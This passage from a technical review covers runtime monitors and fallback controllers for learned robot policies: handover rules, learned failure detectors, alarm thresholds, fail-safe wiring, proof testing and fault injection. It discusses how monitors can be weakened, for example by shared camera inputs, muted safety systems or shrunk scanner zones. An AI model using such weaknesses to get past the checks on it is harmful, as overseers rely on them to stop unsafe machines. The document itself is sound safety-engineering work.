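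The factor must be low enough that the brakes can deliver the slowdown the filter commands. A factor of 3 would let the robot drive at full speed until it is one metre from the shelf and half a metre from the boundary. Its brakes need 0.56 metres to stop it even if they act immediately, so the robot could not slow down as commanded, and the proof that it stays outside the boundary would no longer apply.

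Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) list further drawbacks in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. For some machines the optimisation is hard to finish reliably within each control period. It may also have no solution, for example when one limit requires the robot to brake and another requires it to keep moving. Finding a valid barrier function for a complicated machine with limited motors is still an open problem.

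The shields described earlier apply the same idea to a choice between separate actions. If the robot is too wide to turn around in a certain aisle and another vehicle may enter from the far end, the shield removes "straight ahead" at the entrance, because a collision might become unavoidable once the robot is inside. The policy can still choose any of the remaining actions.

A designer can also *blend* the learned controller's commands with the backup's, gradually giving the backup more weight as the machine nears a limit. This gives smoother movement than a switch. But if the learned controller steers left around a pillar and the backup steers right, an equal blend drives straight into the pillar. Jäger and colleagues point to this kind of cancellation and to the difficulty of proving the blended system safe.

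A filter is useful for a warehouse robot because small corrections let the robot finish its delivery. But it handles a frozen camera poorly, because the policy keeps sending commands based on an old image and the filter may keep correcting them until the battery runs out. A sensible design combines a filter for small corrections with a monitor that hands over to the backup when the corrections become large or frequent.

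### Chattering and the return of control

If the monitor returns control to the policy as soon as the machine is back inside its limits, the two controllers can alternate rapidly, which engineers call *chattering*. For example, the policy speeds up to 1.0 metre per second, the monitor brakes, the speed drops to 0.98, and the policy regains control and speeds up again. With 20 checks a second, this could happen up to ten times a second. Chattering shakes the load and wears out the brakes, and it can make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable alone. Filters can also chatter when small changes near the boundary turn a limit on and off.

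The standard remedy is *hysteresis*, a stricter limit for regaining control than for losing it. For example, the monitor might return control to the warehouse robot's policy only when the robot could stop in half the available distance. With 0.5 metres clear, the policy would lose control at 1.0 metre per second and regain it once the robot slowed to 0.62. A minimum time in backup mode, say two seconds, also helps.

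Hysteresis concerns only the state of the machine. A robot may be standing safely in the middle of an aisle while its policy has no usable visual input. After a single command that was slightly too fast, it is reasonable to return control to the policy automatically, because the error may be isolated. After a failed liveness test, the monitor should keep control until the test passes again. After several handovers within a few minutes, a person should inspect the robot before it continues.

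### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built two working systems. The first was a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to keep a pole hinged to the arm's end upright. The learned controller was a small neural network with 769 parameters, and the backup was a standard linear controller.

The team calculated a single index from the angles and speeds of the arm and pole, using a bowl-shaped function like those described earlier for Lyapunov proofs. The index is 0 when the pole is upright and still, and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. The backup took over when the index reached 1 and gave control back when it fell to 0.1. The monitor ran every 2 milliseconds and also acted as a watchdog by checking that the network's commands were fresh.

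In the reported run, a strong push disturbed the pendulum and the neural network drove it towards falling. The monitor switched control to the backup, which steadied the pendulum, and the network then resumed control. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest trip from sensor reading to network output and back took 3.976 milliseconds, just under the 4-millisecond control period.

The pendulum's monitor checked only the current state, while the switching condition concerns the states that the machine can reach before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting one step ahead, because a single bad command could carry the pole past the point of recovery, but they left the prediction out to save computing time. They argue that their estimate of the recoverable set was much smaller than the real one, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. When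 they varied the pendulum's simulated properties by 5%, they also found no state that the estimate wrongly counted as recoverable. These results are fair evidence that the simpler check was adequate for a laboratory pendulum, but they would be weak support for using it on a machine that can hurt someone.

The second system was a four-wheeled rover in a corridor about 20 metres long, with a top speed of about 3 metres per second. Its monitor used no model of motion. It divided the space around the rover into three zones based on distances measured by laser. An obstacle in the outer zone limited the speed to 1.5 metres per second, and an obstacle in the middle zone limited it to 1 metre per second. An obstacle in the inner zone stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop.

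The team tested the zones in three ways:

- They sent the rover towards an obstacle at close to its top speed, and it stopped without touching it.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the monitor ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds, the time between two laser scans.
- They imitated a cyberattack by doubling the network's speed commands. The rover began to weave between the walls, the zones repeatedly cut its speed, and it reached the end of the corridor without a stop.

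The side zones had to be small because the corridor was only about two metres wide, and wider zones would have caused many needless stops. They were still adequate in normal use, because the network by itself never commanded a speed above 1 metre per second.

Both systems ran the network and the monitor on one chip, separated by a *hypervisor*, a thin layer of software that divides a computer into isolated parts. On the rover, the network and the monitor also used the same laser scanner. If the scanner had frozen on an image of an empty corridor, the network would have kept driving and the monitor would not have stopped it. Nesti and colleagues recommend a separate check for sensor faults but did not build one.

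### A path-following robot with reversed steering

Jäger and colleagues worked with a delivery robot that closely resembles the warehouse robot. Its top speed was 1.5 metres per second, and it received a command every 50 milliseconds. On a pavement, it had to stay within one metre of its planned path.

The robot had two backup controllers, both versions of a simple rule for steering towards a point further along the path. One version could recover from more states, and the other recovered faster. Before any driving, a reachability tool calculated which states each version could recover from, separately for gentle and sharp curves. This took about 100 minutes per version on a laptop. While the robot drove, the monitor only had to predict its state a short time ahead and look up whether at least one backup could still recover from that state. The limits were less conservative when the monitor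 used only the results for the curve ahead than when it used a single set for all curves.

To imitate a dangerous controller, the team reversed the steering commands, so the robot turned left when it should have turned right. They ran four sets of 1,000 trials in a simulation that used the same equations as the proof. Predicting one command ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from the path.

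The results were different on the real robot. The team drove it around circles of three sizes and injected faults at random. The table gives the robot's largest distance from the path in any of the circles.

| Prediction | Backup with the larger recoverable set | Backup with the faster recovery | Both backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
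| 0.50 s | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

The proof used equations that leave out wheel slip, motor delays and limits on acceleration. With the shortest prediction, which was safe according to those equations, the robot ended up as much as 11 metres off its path. Only the longest prediction kept it within one metre in every configuration. A simulator that included wheel slip was a better guide than the ideal equations, since it showed that predicting 0.25 seconds ahead was too short. But 0.5 seconds appeared safe in the simulator and failed on the real robot in 3 of 43 handovers when both backups were available. The failures happened when the monitor switched directly to the faster backup.

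The team found the 0.75-second margin by experiment, and the proof does not cover it. At full speed the margin corresponds to more than a metre of travel, so the monitor sometimes takes over when the policy would have corrected itself. The obvious improvement is to add slip and delays to the equations, which Jäger and colleagues plan to do. Zheng and colleagues also want to use failures found in testing to set the monitor's thresholds, and these results support that.

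In the final test, a neural network that had learned from a human driver steered the robot around an urban track. When the monitor predicted 0.6 seconds ahead, it intervened three times in three runs, for about a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. This excludes interventions at the start and end, which the team attributed to breaks in the planned path. Three runs are too few to estimate reliably how often the system would fail. The monitor took 0.03 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst.

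### Letting the monitor use the learned controller's perception

On roads, a monitor so conservative that it brakes for every nearby object makes a car almost unusable. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this conservatism by letting the monitor and the learned controller exchange data. Sha, a co-author, proposed the original architecture.

They started from their own earlier design, in which a conventional laser-based detector looks for obstacles that the neural network has missed and brakes the car if it finds one. The detector is proven to find any obstacle tall enough for its distance. But it has no data on where the lanes are, so it also brakes for a car parked beside the road.

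The new design adds two links between the network and the monitor. The first sends lane positions to the monitor, which then brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for those in the next lane and ignores the rest. The second sends the network the position of an obstacle the network missed, so that it can plan a way around. The monitor checks the new plan and brakes if it is still unsafe.

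The team tested the first link in a driving simulator. To simulate the network failing to detect an obstacle, they recorded its commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each system ten times in each situation.

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle beside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 collisions | No collisions, 10 trips completed |
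| Earlier monitor | No collisions | No collisions, 1 trip completed |
| Monitor with lane data | No collisions | No collisions, 7 trips completed |

They tested the second link in another simulator with a different driving program, and the car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs. All the obstacles were stationary, and no experiment used both links together, because the first network cannot accept outside information about obstacles.

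The first link makes the monitor depend on the component it is supposed to check. If the network places the lane boundary a metre too far to the left, the monitor may ignore an obstacle directly in front of the car. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that safety standards prohibit a safety layer from relying on unverified learned output in this way.

They reply that lane detection and obstacle detection are independent, since neither uses the other's result. The earlier monitor protected only against missed obstacles, and the new one does so just as well when the network detects the lanes correctly. If the network gets the lanes wrong, the car may drift into oncoming traffic whatever the monitor does about obstacles. They compare correct lane detection to working brakes, which every such design has to assume. They therefore allow the monitor to use only outputs that are independent in this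 sense, and prove that using anything the obstacle detector depends on would break the guarantee.

The reply is correct about the guarantee, but the proof assumes that the sensors work. The definition of independence allows both functions to use the same sensors, and in the network tested, both outputs come from a single trained model. Low sun or a frozen camera could therefore corrupt both outputs at once, a common-cause failure that the proof does not cover.

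The paper also concedes that the new design is riskier than the old one when both functions fail. It calls the difference marginal, but its formula allows a large one. Suppose a lane error alone causes an accident 10% of the time, an unnoticed obstacle causes one 90% of the time, and a lane error misleads the new monitor half the time. When both functions fail, the chance of an accident is 10% with the old monitor, about 50% with the new one and 91% with no monitor.

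The second link is much easier to accept because the monitor still checks the result, but it needs a deadline. The published procedure has the monitor request a new plan before braking and sets no time limit, so a network that has hung could delay braking. In a warehouse, where occasional needless stops do little harm, a designer could adopt the second link with a limit of, say, 50 milliseconds and leave out the first.

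### Cooling plants and aircraft

Google used a similar arrangement in 2018, when it let a learned controller that had previously only made recommendations to operators run the cooling in some of its data centres. Every five minutes, the controller proposed new settings based on thousands of sensor readings, and the local control system checked them against limits the operators had set. If the controller went outside those limits, or an operator wanted to take over, the plant went back to its conventional control rules. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%. Google's researchers later tried a learned controller on the cooling systems of two other facilities, with the building equipment maker Trane, and in 2022 reported savings of 9% and 13%.

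Cooling is well suited to a handover. Temperatures in a large building usually change over minutes, so the monitor has plenty of time to hand over control, and the backup controller has already run the plant for years.

Aircraft leave little time for a handover. The X-62A is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force rebuilt to be flown by experimental software. If the aircraft exceeds set limits, control returns to its ordinary flight computer and the safety pilots on board. Learned controllers first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 one flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The Air Force has since started converting more F-16s for similar tests.

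Aviation also has a standard for this approach, F3269, which ASTM International published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and extended to other aircraft in 2021. It describes how to keep an aircraft within safe bounds when it contains a function too complex to certify by the usual methods. The standard calls the approach *run-time assurance* and the backups *recovery control functions*.

*Safe Experimentation with LLM-Controlled UAVs* (Harris, 2025) uses the same terms for a small drone controlled by a language model. An independent module enforced no-fly zones, some active only at certain times, and made many small corrections to keep the drone in a narrow air corridor. When another aircraft came too close, the module predicted the conflict, steered the drone east, then let it finish its mission. Harris reports no violations, but he doesn't say how many runs there were, and he co-founded the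 company that makes the module.

The requirements from the tests are more useful than the results. The language model must send its commands in a fixed format and handle rejected commands. The module must decide within a fixed time, avoid switching back and forth, and log each intervention with the limit that caused it. For each type of violation, engineers must also prove that the recovery action brings the drone to a safe state. Harris lists verifying the module's components as future work.

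## Whether the monitor may itself be a learned model

A handover limit works only when the danger shows up in a quantity such as distance, speed or bank angle. If the warehouse robot's arm holds a blade to cut the tape on boxes, a hand and a flap of cardboard can be equally close to the blade, and a limit on the motor's force would act only after the blade had touched the hand. The arm might also pick up drain cleaner instead of juice, in a bottle of the same size and weight. To detect either problem from a camera image, a monitor has to recognise what the image shows, which at present takes a trained network.

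Engineers should first look for a simpler solution than a learned monitor, such as a guard around a blade or a barcode reader for bottles. But a robot that handles thousands of products cannot have a guard for every hazard, which is the main argument for learned monitors.

A learned monitor is also easier to test than the policy because less is required of it. If it has to catch 90% of failures, engineers can stage 29 failures and check that it catches them all. A monitor that catches fewer than 90% has less than a 5% chance of passing. Showing a 99% catch rate with the same confidence takes 299 staged failures without a miss, and 99.9% takes nearly 3,000.

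One objection to a learned monitor, though, is that the staged failures have to resemble real ones. A learned monitor is also as hard to interpret and predict as the policy. Andrew Johnson, a functional safety specialist at the chip designer Imagination Technologies, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Limiting AI/ML Tools To Ensure Physical AI Safety, Security* that the difficulty is gaining confidence about unseen scenarios, and that data sets of unsafe events are generally small.

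### Four ways to detect a failing policy

Most recent failure detectors score each moment of a run (one attempt at a task) and raise an alarm when the score gets too high.

A learned monitor can use the policy's internal features, which are the numbers in its last layers that summarise the image and the instruction. *SAFE* (2025) describes a small second network that turns these features into a failure score. This network learns from recorded runs that people have labelled as successes or failures, and it adds less than a millisecond to each step. In one simulated test, failures on different tasks produced similar features, which suggests that such a detector might work on tasks it was not trained on.

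**Measuring disagreement among sampled actions.** A policy that samples its actions at random can produce several for the same image, and widely scattered actions suggest that it has no clear plan. Spread alone can mislead, because a policy that is working well may produce some actions that pass a pillar on the left and others that pass it on the right. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore sorts the sampled actions into bins and calculates the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of actions in each bin. Ten samples split evenly between two bins, one for left and one for right, give an entropy of 1, while ten samples in ten different bins give about 3.3.

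Sampling can be slow. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, timed a method that samples 256 possible action sequences at each step and checks whether they agree with those from the previous step. It took 1.45 seconds per step, during which the warehouse robot would travel 2.2 metres. The score they propose took 0.04 seconds.

One common way to compare new images with known data uses two networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to reproduce the first's outputs on data from successful runs. Their outputs agree on familiar images and usually differ on unfamiliar ones, so the monitor uses the difference as its score. This method needs no examples of failure, but it may raise false alarms because a policy can often handle an unfamiliar scene.

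A vision-language model, which accepts images and text, can answer a question such as "Is the robot holding the right bottle?" Römer and colleagues object that these models are slow and raise an alarm only once an error is visible. That rules them out when a person's hand is near a blade, but a robot arm can wait two seconds for an answer before it puts a bottle into a customer's box.

### Setting the alarm threshold

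*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that sets the threshold from successful runs. Suppose engineers accept false alarms in 5% of successful runs.

1. They record 99 successful runs and note the highest score in each.
2. They sort these 99 peaks and take the 95th smallest as the threshold.
3. If the next successful run happens under the same conditions, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the enlarged ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%.

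With M recorded runs and an accepted false-alarm rate δ, the threshold is the score at position (M + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, when the runs' peak scores are ranked from lowest to highest. Scores often change during a task, so many detectors set the threshold at each moment to the average score of successful runs at that moment, plus a margin.

With ten successful runs, the lowest false-alarm rate the method can guarantee is 1 in 11, or about 9%, because a lower rate would require position 11 in a list of ten. Römer and colleagues used ten calibration runs for each of their two real-robot tasks and averaged their results over target rates from 1% to 10%. Ten runs can support at most the 10% target. Guaranteeing a rate of one false alarm in 1,000 runs takes 999 successful runs.

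It also assumes that new runs come from the same conditions as the recorded ones. A new lamp, a new product or an updated policy can break this assumption. The guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it, so engineers have to measure missed failures separately.

### What the detectors achieved

Römer and colleagues tested their detector on three simulated tasks, such as stacking blocks, and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. They provoked failures by changing, for example, the size of the blocks or the starting shape of the rope. The detector raises an alarm only when the images look unfamiliar and the sampled actions are scattered. It caught 91% of failures but flagged 35% of successful runs. On average, it caught failures after 30% of the maximum run length.

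That result used a threshold without the conformal guarantee. With a guaranteed threshold, the detector caught 72% of failures, flagging them 47% of the way through the permitted time, and also flagged 16% of successes. This false-alarm rate is still above the target rates, probably because the tests included unfamiliar scenes that the guarantee does not cover. The researchers also picked the settings that did best on these same tasks, so results may well be worse on new tasks.

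Xu and colleagues, most of them at Toyota Research Institute, trained their detectors only on successful runs. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged. The best detector for each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on a real two-armed robot that folded towels and wiped up spills. On average, the best detectors raised the alarm before a successful run would have ended.

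The conformal assumption also failed in tests on the real robot when the team crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula next to it, or used a green towel after training the robot with white and grey ones. Thresholds set on familiar scenes then sometimes flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. The team suggests that some of these successes were slow or jerky enough to warrant an alarm. That is plausible, but frequent alarms would still keep stopping a robot in a warehouse.

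*SAFE* reports a similar drop on new tasks. The researchers used 13 tasks on a real robot arm, such as closing a drawer, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each. On tasks from its training, the better version of the detector scored a random failed run higher than a random successful one 87% of the time. On new tasks this fell to 64%, where guessing would give 50%. In three of five sets of tests, the false-alarm rate on new tasks exceeded the rate the researchers had set.

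In one simulated test, the detector flagged 40% of the failures after the first time step, before the robot had done anything wrong. It had presumably learned which starting situations the policy handles badly. An operator could use such predictions to refuse a job before the robot starts it.

All three studies count a run as a failure when the robot does not complete its task, whether or not it does harm. A robot that puts a marker in the cup but knocks somebody's arm on the way therefore counts as a success. Engineers who want a detector for hands near blades would have to relabel the runs and test the detector again.

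### When most alarms are false

Suppose a detector catches 95% of failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of successful episodes, which is far better than any result above. If one episode in 1,000 is a failure, then 100,000 episodes contain 100 failures and 99,900 successes. The detector raises 95 real alarms and 999 false ones:

95 / (95 + 999) = 0.087

About 9% of the alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 1,000.

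The time lost to false alarms depends on what the alarm does. The next table assumes that the warehouse robot completes 500 episodes a day. A false stop loses five minutes, because a worker has to walk over and release the robot. A false slowdown to half speed lasts ten seconds and loses five seconds of work. The last two rows use the rates that Römer and colleagues measured.

| Failures caught / successes flagged | Share of alarms that are real | False alarms a day | Lost if each one stops the robot | Lost if each one slows it |
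|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% / 1% | 1 in 12 | 5 | 25 minutes | 25 seconds |
| 72% / 16% | 1 in 223 | 80 | 6.7 hours | 7 minutes |
| 91% / 35% | 1 in 385 | 175 | 14.6 hours | 15 minutes |

The last two rows make the detector look somewhat worse than it would in ordinary use, because its tests contained more unfamiliar scenes than a normal working day would. A detector with rates near these is still useless for stopping the robot, but it is quite practical for slowing it. Slowing the robot also protects people. At 0.75 metres per second, with fast detection, the robot and a person walking towards it need to be 1.33 metres apart instead of 2.54.

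A slowdown is not enough for the blade, but the arm could retract it for a few seconds and then carry on without a worker's help. If every false alarm needs a worker, someone who has already released the robot after eleven of them may also check less carefully the next time it stops.

### Whether the monitor fails on the same inputs

The detectors in *SAFE* and in Römer and colleagues' study use the outputs of the policy's own image-processing layers. This is an advantage because changes in these outputs can affect the policy's commands. But it also creates a common-cause failure. If the layers produce nearly the same output for a crouching worker as for a box, the detector receives that output too and has little information to tell the two apart.

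Such a detector can also miss a frozen camera, because an old picture of an empty aisle resembles normal input and the policy's sampled actions for it are consistent. The liveness checks are therefore still needed.

The closest measurement is in *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026). *SAFECAST* tested the *SAFE* detector on a real robot arm amid clutter, changed lighting and new objects, changes that often make learned policies fail. It reported F1 scores, which are high when a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are real. For one policy, the detector scored 0.41, while an alarm that sounded on every run would have scored 0.73. For a second policy, the detector scored 0.75 and the constant alarm would have scored 0.77.

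The team then added runs with altered scenes and reworded instructions to detector training and calibration. This raised the scores to 0.54 and 0.81, so the first detector was still worse than a constant alarm. The results show that detectors can get worse in the conditions where policies tend to fail, but not how much of this comes from the shared image processing. Finding out would require running a detector with its own camera and network on the same failures.

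Even if the monitor and the policy share no parts, a good test result can be misleading when failures cluster in unusual scenes. Suppose 1% of episodes happen in unusual scenes, where the policy fails one time in ten and the monitor misses half the failures. In ordinary scenes, the policy fails once in 10,000 episodes and the monitor misses 5% of the failures. About nine in ten failures then happen in unusual scenes, and the monitor misses 46% of all failures, though engineers who tested it only in ordinary scenes would expect it to miss 5%.

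### Nvidia's Halos and the case for a fixed last decision

In June 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced Halos for Robotics, a safety system that combines chips, an operating system and safety software. Agility is using parts of it to detect people around its humanoid robot Digit. At the time, the software was in early access, and Digit's system still needed certification by an outside body.

Mint quotes Amit Goel, who directs robotics work at the company, as saying that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" have to communicate often and with much more context. He argues that a safety system with more information can let the robot keep working when conditions are safe. A laser scanner that detects something 1.5 metres away has to stop the robot, but a system that can also identify the object and its direction of travel may not need to.

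In one application Nvidia describes, cameras on the walls of a warehouse feed a trained network that tracks people and vehicles. A second component checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data. A *finite state machine* makes the final decision using a short list of fixed rules, such as "if a person enters the area, stop". It runs on a separate section of the computer with its own power and clock.

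This design already follows part of the opposing view by keeping the final decision to stop simple and fixed. Engineers can check every rule in a state machine, which they cannot do with a neural network. Semiconductor Engineering similarly concludes that an AI tool probably should not have sole charge of a humanoid robot, although one engineer it quotes expects great security benefits from a tamper-proof AI monitor. Government agencies have also warned against letting language models make safety decisions.

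*Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (Chen and Nan, 2026) tests a learned last step, and its results support this caution. A network estimates the collision risk of each command, then passes, corrects or replaces the command. In simulation, the network cut the share of runs with a collision from 70% to zero for a robot arm, but only from 65% to 41% in a large maze. The arm's result comes from 100 runs, so the true rate could still be as high as 3%. The network improves the policy substantially, but it would be a poor final safeguard.

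However, fixed rules depend on the accuracy of the information they receive. Nvidia's state machine can also *mute*, or temporarily switch off, a vehicle's own safety system. In the company's example, an automated forklift loading a trailer crawls or stops because its onboard sensors mistake the trailer walls and cargo for obstacles. The state machine mutes the onboard system when the cameras show the forklift inside the trailer and nobody in the loading area. It turns the system back on when a worker enters or the camera images deteriorate.

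TÜV Rheinland, a certification company, has inspected the concept, and the productivity problem is real. But if, for example, the onboard scanner misses one person in 10,000 and the cameras miss one in 100, a person who walks up to the forklift while the scanner is muted is 100 times as likely to go undetected. A safer design would use a simple position switch at the trailer entrance to select a smaller scanner zone inside, and would limit the forklift to a speed at which that zone is large enough.

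### Monitors that may only add trips

A learned monitor can be useful without weakening the rest of the shutdown path if it is allowed to add trips but never to suppress one. The machine then stops when either a fixed limit or the learned monitor trips. Suppose the fixed limits miss one dangerous situation in 1,000. If the learned monitor catches 90% of those, the two together miss one in 10,000. If it catches none, the miss rate stays at one in 1,000.

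The wiring can enforce this rule. In a de-energise-to-trip design, the learned monitor gets its own relay contact in series with the others, so it can open the circuit but cannot close it when another contact is open. For slowdowns, the safety controller applies

permitted speed = the lower of the fixed limit and the learned monitor's limit

Retraining the learned monitor does not change the fixed limits, but it can cause spurious trips or remove the extra protection the monitor provides, so each new version needs its own tests. If the blade relies on the learned monitor to detect hands, it must also retract whenever the monitor stops responding.

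Designers can break the rule without changing the wiring. A company might shrink the scanner's zone from 3.4 metres to two because the new person detector works so well in tests. The detector still can't cancel a trip, but the fixed layer now stops the robot later, and the robot depends on the detector to respond to anyone between two and 3.4 metres away.

The rule suits machines that can stop safely. On a drone or a two-legged robot, a learned monitor should trigger only a mild response, such as flying more slowly or stepping back from people. Only the fixed limits should make the machine land or sit down.

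## Testing the shutdown path and preventing its bypass

Fixed limits and learned monitors stop the warehouse robot through the same relays and brakes, which can break without anyone noticing. Somebody repairs a failed drive motor because the robot stands still, but if a relay's contacts weld together, the robot works as before and the fault shows only when the relay has to open.

Frequent stops may not reveal such a fault. The robot may halt for passers-by fifty times a day, but the drive brakes it each time. The mechanical brake has to stop a moving robot only when the drive fails to, perhaps once in several years. It also closes whenever the robot parks, but that doesn't show it could stop a loaded robot at full speed.

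### How often a hidden fault meets an emergency

A *proof test* looks for faults that would otherwise stay hidden until the shutdown path has to act. The longer the gap between tests, the more likely the path is to be broken already when an emergency comes. Lundteigen and Rausand derive the usual formula for this probability in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian university NTNU.

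Suppose hidden dangerous faults occur in one channel at a constant rate λ, and a test every T hours finds all of them. The probability that the channel has failed by t hours after a test is

F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt

as long as λt is small. An emergency can come at any moment between two tests, so the engineer averages this probability over the interval:

average probability of failure on demand = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

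The probability climbs in a nearly straight line from zero to λT, and the average is half the final value. For a brake with λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, about one hidden fault in 114 years, the formula gives:

| Time between tests | Average probability of failure on demand | Range | Faulty brakes in a fleet of 1,000, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.00037 | SIL 3 | 0.4 |
| One year | 0.0044 | SIL 2 | 4 |
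| Ten years | 0.044 | SIL 1 | 44 |

The brake is the same in every row. With yearly tests, it fails in about one emergency in 228. If it goes ten years without a test, it fails in an average of one emergency in 23 over that period.

The table covers only the brake. The shutdown path's probability of failure is the sum of the probabilities for its sensor, logic and final element, so three parts with this fault rate and yearly tests would reach 0.013, which is in the SIL 1 range. The formula also assumes that the fault rate stays constant as a part ages, but brakes wear out, so the ten-year figure is probably too low.

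Most proof tests find nothing. At this fault rate, yearly tests on 1,000 robots would find about nine faulty brakes a year. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a part with twice this rate passes about 56 yearly tests before one reveals a fault, so the owner of a single robot could easily conclude that the tests are a waste of time.

The formula suits only functions that are rarely needed. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* limits it to functions with at most one demand a year, and advises keeping the expected number of demands between tests well below one. Otherwise, a real emergency is likely to reveal a fault before a test does.

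### What automatic self-tests leave undetected

Safety controllers also test themselves while the machine runs. *Diagnostic coverage* is the share of dangerous faults that these self-tests detect:

diagnostic coverage = rate of detected dangerous faults / rate of all dangerous faults

If a channel has 10⁻⁵ dangerous faults per hour and its self-tests detect 90% of them, the rate of undetected dangerous faults is 10⁻⁶ per hour, the λ used above. Raising the coverage to 99% cuts λ to 10⁻⁷ and the yearly-test figure to 0.00044. These figures hold only if the machine stops, or someone promptly repairs the fault, when a self-test fails.

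Wen and Tan (2026), in *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System*, show how engineers arrive at such a percentage. For their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, they worked with Volvo Group on a two-channel emergency stop for driverless vehicles in places such as ports and mines. The channels run on two different processors on one chip. Each reads the stop button independently and sends its result to the other 200 times a second. If the two disagree for 30 milliseconds, the channel that detects the disagreement enters an error state. Each channel also compares two copies of its important data every millisecond, checks its program against a stored checksum and tests its processor.

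Wen and Tan tested the design by unplugging single inputs and using a serial connection to simulate faults in the memory, the stored program and the processor. The channels went into the error state in every case they report. But most of the simulated faults only set the flag that a self-test would set after finding a fault, so they show that a channel reacts to the flag, not that the self-test would detect damaged memory. The checksum test was somewhat stronger because it altered the calculated checksum, and the comparison then had to detect the mismatch.

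They estimated the diagnostic coverage at 96% for one channel and 93% for the other:

| Part | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 99% | 99% |
| Logic | 90% | 80% |
| Outputs | 99% | 99% |
| Average | 96% | 93% |

These are typical values from ISO 13849-1 for each kind of self-test, not measurements. The 99% for the outputs is the hardest to accept, since the prototype's outputs only switched indicator lamps, and nothing checked whether a relay or brake had responded. Counting the outputs as 0% would lower the averages to about 63% and 60%. Wen and Tan acknowledge that their design does not cover faults in the output hardware and propose adding a circuit that reads the outputs back.

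A channel in the error state sends neither a stop request nor a signal that it is healthy. The output stage must treat a missing health signal as a stop request, or a vehicle with a broken channel could keep driving.

Even good self-tests miss some faults. They cannot detect that a pallet has tilted a scanner towards the floor if the scanner's signal still looks plausible, or that someone has entered a trip limit wrongly in both channels.

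### Testing as far as the brake

A technician can test the logic by simulating a scanner signal and checking that the safety controller switches off its output. This takes seconds but doesn't test the scanner or the brake. HSE warns that untested parts eventually dominate the failure rate, however well technicians test the rest.

HSE gives the example of a valve on a plant that shuts down every four years. The valve develops dangerous faults at a rate of 0.016 a year. A partial test, which moves the valve slightly without closing it, can detect sticking and solenoid failure, which together account for 0.009 faults a year. Only a full test can detect the other 0.007, which include leaking when the valve is closed.

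| Testing | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| Full test every four years | 0.032 |
| The same, with a partial test every three months | 0.015 |
| The same, with a partial test every hour | 0.014 |

HSE invented the fault rates, but they illustrate a real limit. Even constant partial testing cannot bring the figure below 0.014, because the faults it misses can persist for up to four years. To reach the SIL 2 range with quarterly partial tests, the plant would need a full test about every two and a half years.

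Operations Engineer's *Testing of safety systems*, an article about an industry guide, says that process plants may rarely be able to take a safety system out of service and test it from end to end. According to HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, tests also miss faults because some parts, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions, work only once, and because some tests would expose workers to toxic or flammable material.

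A warehouse robot is much easier to test. A technician can load it to its limit, drive it at full speed towards a foam dummy and measure where it stops. With detection in 0.20 seconds, it should stop in about 0.94 metres. A second run with the drive's braking switched off tests the mechanical brake alone. The technician should also test the two relays separately, as the NRC required for reactor trip devices after Salem. A test can leave a stop disabled, as the missing padlock at Buncefield showed, so someone else should check afterwards that everything is back in its working position.

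### Injecting faults into a learned controller

The tests so far show that the robot stops when the monitor sends a stop signal. *Fault injection* deliberately makes the controller fail to test whether the monitor detects the failure.

UniLabSim's *Hardware Safety Layers*, the documentation of a software package for robots with trained policies, recommends three such tests for the software between the policy and the motors. The engineer sends an action containing NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation such as 0/0), sends a joint target outside the permitted range, and cuts off the policy's output. The NaN test catches checks such as "stop if the speed is above 1.5", which let NaN through because any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false.

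These three tests are a good start but include neither frozen nor replayed camera images. A fuller set for the warehouse robot could look like this, with time limits from the checks described earlier:

| Fault | How to cause it | Expected response | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped model | End the policy's program while the robot is driving | Trip | 0.15 s after the last command |
| Frozen camera | Repeat one image with new counters and timestamps | Trip | 0.5 s |
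| Replayed data | Feed in a recording of an empty aisle | Trip | 0.5 s |
| Invalid action | Send NaN or too few numbers | The command never reaches the drive, and the robot trips if no valid one follows | 0.15 s after the last valid command |
| Out-of-range action | Command 3 m/s | The safety controller caps the speed at 1.5 m/s and trips if such commands continue | Cap at once, trip within 0.15 s |
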